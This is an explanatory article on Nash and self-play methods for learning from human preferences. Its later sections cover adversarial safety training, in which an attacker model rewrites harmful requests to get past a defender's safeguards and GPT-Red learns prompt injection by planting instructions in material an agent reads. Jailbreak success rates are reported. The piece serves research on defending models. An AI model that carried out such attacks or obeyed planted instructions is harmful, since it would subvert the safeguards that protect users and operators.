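Storing every past model takes a lot of storage, but a single policy can replace the mixture. Swamy, Dann and colleagues point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that a convex set of policies always contains one that behaves exactly like the mixture. The policies a network can represent don't generally form a convex set, so in practice one would train a network to imitate replies sampled from the mixture. If the probability this network gives to every set of replies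 is within κ of the mixture's, its win rate against any opponent is also within κ of the mixture's.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score each reply, and the language model learns to write replies with high scores. The usual Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other.

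Scores put all replies in a single order, but a group's preferences may not fit one. Suppose three people rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues use an example like this to argue for a different approach. They train a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply y to reply y′. Two policies then compete to write the preferred reply. Their win rates add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, it writes each reply with probability 1/3. Munos and colleagues also show that a small change in the mix of people can switch the RLHF solution from always writing one reply to always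 writing another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

They add a penalty for straying from a reference model μ, usually the model before this stage of training:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how much a policy differs from μ. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the preference model is reliable. It also gives the game a unique equilibrium, which generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game.

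Their algorithm, Nash-MD, updates the policy πₜ in two steps. It first forms a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference model,

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

and then favours replies that do well against this mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ)).

The guarantee concerns the last iterate. Let Dₜ be the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and πₜ. The equilibrium policy never loses to mₜ in the penalised game, and from this Munos and colleagues derive

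Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ητ) Dₜ + 2η².

The pull towards μ produces the factor 1 − ητ, and the finite step size adds the term 2η². With suitably shrinking steps, the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Without a penalty, τ = 0, so the factor is 1 and the inequality no longer implies that the divergence decreases.

The theorem assumes that the probability of each reply can be adjusted separately, and its bound is loose when the penalty is small. Munos and colleagues trained their language models for 10,000 steps with a penalty of τ = 0.008, which would give a bound of 12.5 on the divergence. Two policies with a divergence that large can put almost all their probability on different replies.

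Munos and colleagues tested the approach on text summarisation, with a larger language model as the judge. One variant, Nash-EMA, trains against an opponent whose weights are a moving average of past weights. They say this opponent isn't guaranteed to behave like a mixture of past policies, but could be a reasonable approximation of one. The judge preferred the averaged network to the last iterate 65.9% of the time with a decay rate of 0.9995, and 48.0% of the time with a decay rate of 0.999. The second result is within the margin of error of 50%.

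Munos and colleagues found that the best version of Nash-MD beat every other model they compared, including the RLHF baseline, against which it won 59.8% of the time. They caution that this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. Win rates against a fixed list of models also don't measure the distance to an equilibrium. To estimate that, one would have to train a new model to beat the candidate.

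### One player against itself

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, uses the symmetry of the preference game to train one player instead of two. If two players start with the same policy and use the same no-regret algorithm, they make the same updates and their policies stay identical, so a single player competing against its own current policy gives the same result. If that player's regret after T rounds is R, its average policy is an equilibrium to within 2R/T.

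With payoffs between −1 and 1, multiplicative weights over N possible replies has an error of at most 8√(ln N / T) after T rounds. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies of 100 tokens, but ln N is only about 1,082, so about 7 million rounds would reduce the bound to 0.1. However, each round has to adjust the probability of every possible reply, which a network can only approximate.

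This guarantee is for the average, and the theoretical version of SPO returns the mixture of all past policies. The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models, and one experiment shows why the choice between a mixture and a single policy matters. A simulated four-legged robot chose where to stop, and each position lost to positions slightly further around a circle. During training, the robot's stopping point moved around the circle repeatedly. Together the policies covered the circle, as the equilibrium requires, but a single policy that always stops in one place loses to one that stops slightly further on.

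The practical version scores each attempt by its win rate against a queue of the last 10 to 100 attempts, so the opponent is a mixture of recent policies. This shortcut does not work for language models, because a reply can only be compared with other replies to the same prompt, so the model has to write at least two replies to each prompt.

### Faster algorithms and last iterates

Newer algorithms reach a given duality gap in fewer steps, and several have guarantees for the last iterate. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how many steps each needs to reach a gap of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors in the first four rows.

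| Algorithm | Steps needed | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO (a later self-play method) | 1/δ² | Average |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 1/δ² | Last iterate |
| ONPO (optimistic mirror descent) | 1/δ | Average |
| Extragradient preference optimisation | 1/δ | Last iterate |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ), after an initial phase | Last iterate |

The last row is Chen and colleagues' own result. It needs no KL penalty, so the policy converges to an equilibrium of the original preference game. But the proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible reply a positive probability. Every reply, including gibberish, would then win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. The bound on the length of the initial phase also contains the factor N²/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability of any reply at the equilibrium the algorithm approaches. Since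 p is at most 1/N, this factor is at least 10²⁴ for 1,000 replies.

A model that learns only from its own samples may also take very long to discover the replies favoured at equilibrium. When the penalty is weak (small τ), these can be replies that the reference model almost never writes. With τ = 0.1, the ratio between the probabilities of two replies can differ from its value under the reference model by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient as 1/τ grows, and that adding deliberate exploration removes this exponential dependence.

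Much of this work still builds on the original two-player game. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise states that giving up the Bradley–Terry assumption accommodates more preference data, but that the last iterate then converges only with careful, conservative updates. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has the players move in sequence, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more players. With more than two players, low regret does not in general bring the averages close to a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues prove that it does when each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games and the players' payoffs sum to zero.

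### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the two players have different roles, attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to play both. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender's safeguards, or a harmless request so that it looks suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

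The defender gains a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

The full game is not zero-sum, because both players earn a bonus for using the required format and the attacker earns another for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues interpret these bonuses as soft constraints on a zero-sum game, but this interpretation becomes exact only as the bonuses become infinitely large.

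Sharing the weights is another departure from the theory, because the players can no longer choose their policies independently. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one network in both roles, with complementary rewards based on a judge's score from 1 to 5. Because the two rewards always add up to a constant, their sum provides no training signal, so the training has to credit the text written in each role with that role's reward alone.

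*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains separate attacker and defender models, and does not require their rewards to be opposites. Dropping that requirement gives more freedom in designing the rewards, but the proof of the averaging theorem no longer applies, because it relies on the payoffs cancelling when we add the two players' regrets.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

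Liu and colleagues prove that if the zero-sum game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. If one prompt produced an unsafe answer, with a score of −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score would be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The premise that refusing scores at least 0 holds only if the first reward is at least as large as the second, because refusing a harmless request earns the first and loses the second. The theorem also defines safety by the judge's verdict, and it does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

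The proof assumes a fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. For sampled answers, it shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. If good answers score 1 and unsafe ones −1, up to half the answers to a prompt could be unsafe, as long as the attacker never sends that prompt at equilibrium. *MAGIC* (2026) avoids this problem by using a stronger concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Such a defender never gives an unsafe answer when a safe one would score higher.

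### Measured results

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that had already received safety training. The first three columns of figures show how often disguised harmful requests produced harmful answers in three test sets. The training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversation.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
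|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Self-play helped more than training on fixed attacks, though the model refused a few more harmless requests. But the model was far from the equilibrium in the theorem. In the training runs that Liu and colleagues plot, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, so success against that attacker is a poor measure of worst-case safety. An attack spread over several messages still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%. The attacker in the training game sends only one message, so even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee safety against such attacks.

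The attackers behaved more as the theory predicts. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. An attacker gains nothing from varying its tactics unless the defender keeps learning, which makes a repeated tactic less effective.

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale, training an attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The game isn't zero-sum, because neither player gets full reward when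 the defender resists the attack but fails at its task.

The attacker, GPT-Red, trains against a varied population of defenders that are learning at the same time. The population acts as a mixed strategy made up of current models instead of past ones. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5-series model up to GPT-5.5, and succeeded in more scenarios than human testers in a test based on a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless write that robustness "remains far from solved".

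### Pools of past attacks

Text attacks are easy to store and reuse, so a developer can keep the prompts from every round of attacks and train each new defender on all of them. If every round has equal weight and training finds the best policy, the new defender is a best response to the attacker's whole history, which is the defender's update in fictitious play.

A penalty gives this procedure low regret, as it does in the one-weight game. With the KL penalty, regret after T rounds of the penalised game grows like (ln T)/τ, at least over policies.

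Real pools can differ from the attacker's history in several ways. If the first round left 900 prompts and two later rounds left 50 each, sampling uniformly from the pool gives the first round 90% of the weight. Choosing a round at random and then a prompt from that round gives the rounds equal weight. Keeping only successful attacks also changes the mixture, and a defender trained on nothing else could learn to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues include harmless requests to prevent this. A short queue, like the one Swamy and colleagues use, covers only recent history, so the defender may forget how to resist older attacks.

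If the pool stops growing, the defender learns a best response to a fixed mixture of attacks. Wallace and colleagues warn that models can quickly overfit to the patterns in such limited datasets and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. For example, when Liu and colleagues trained a defender on fixed attacks, it soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks, but it did worse than the self-play model on most tests with new attacks.

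The mixture of all the defenders is close to optimal if the defender has low regret and the attacks are nearly worst-case, by the earlier bound for an attacker who responds to the current model. A larger pool of attacks does not make up for weak ones, because it contains only attacks that someone has already found. The bound also applies to the mixture, whereas developers normally release a single network.
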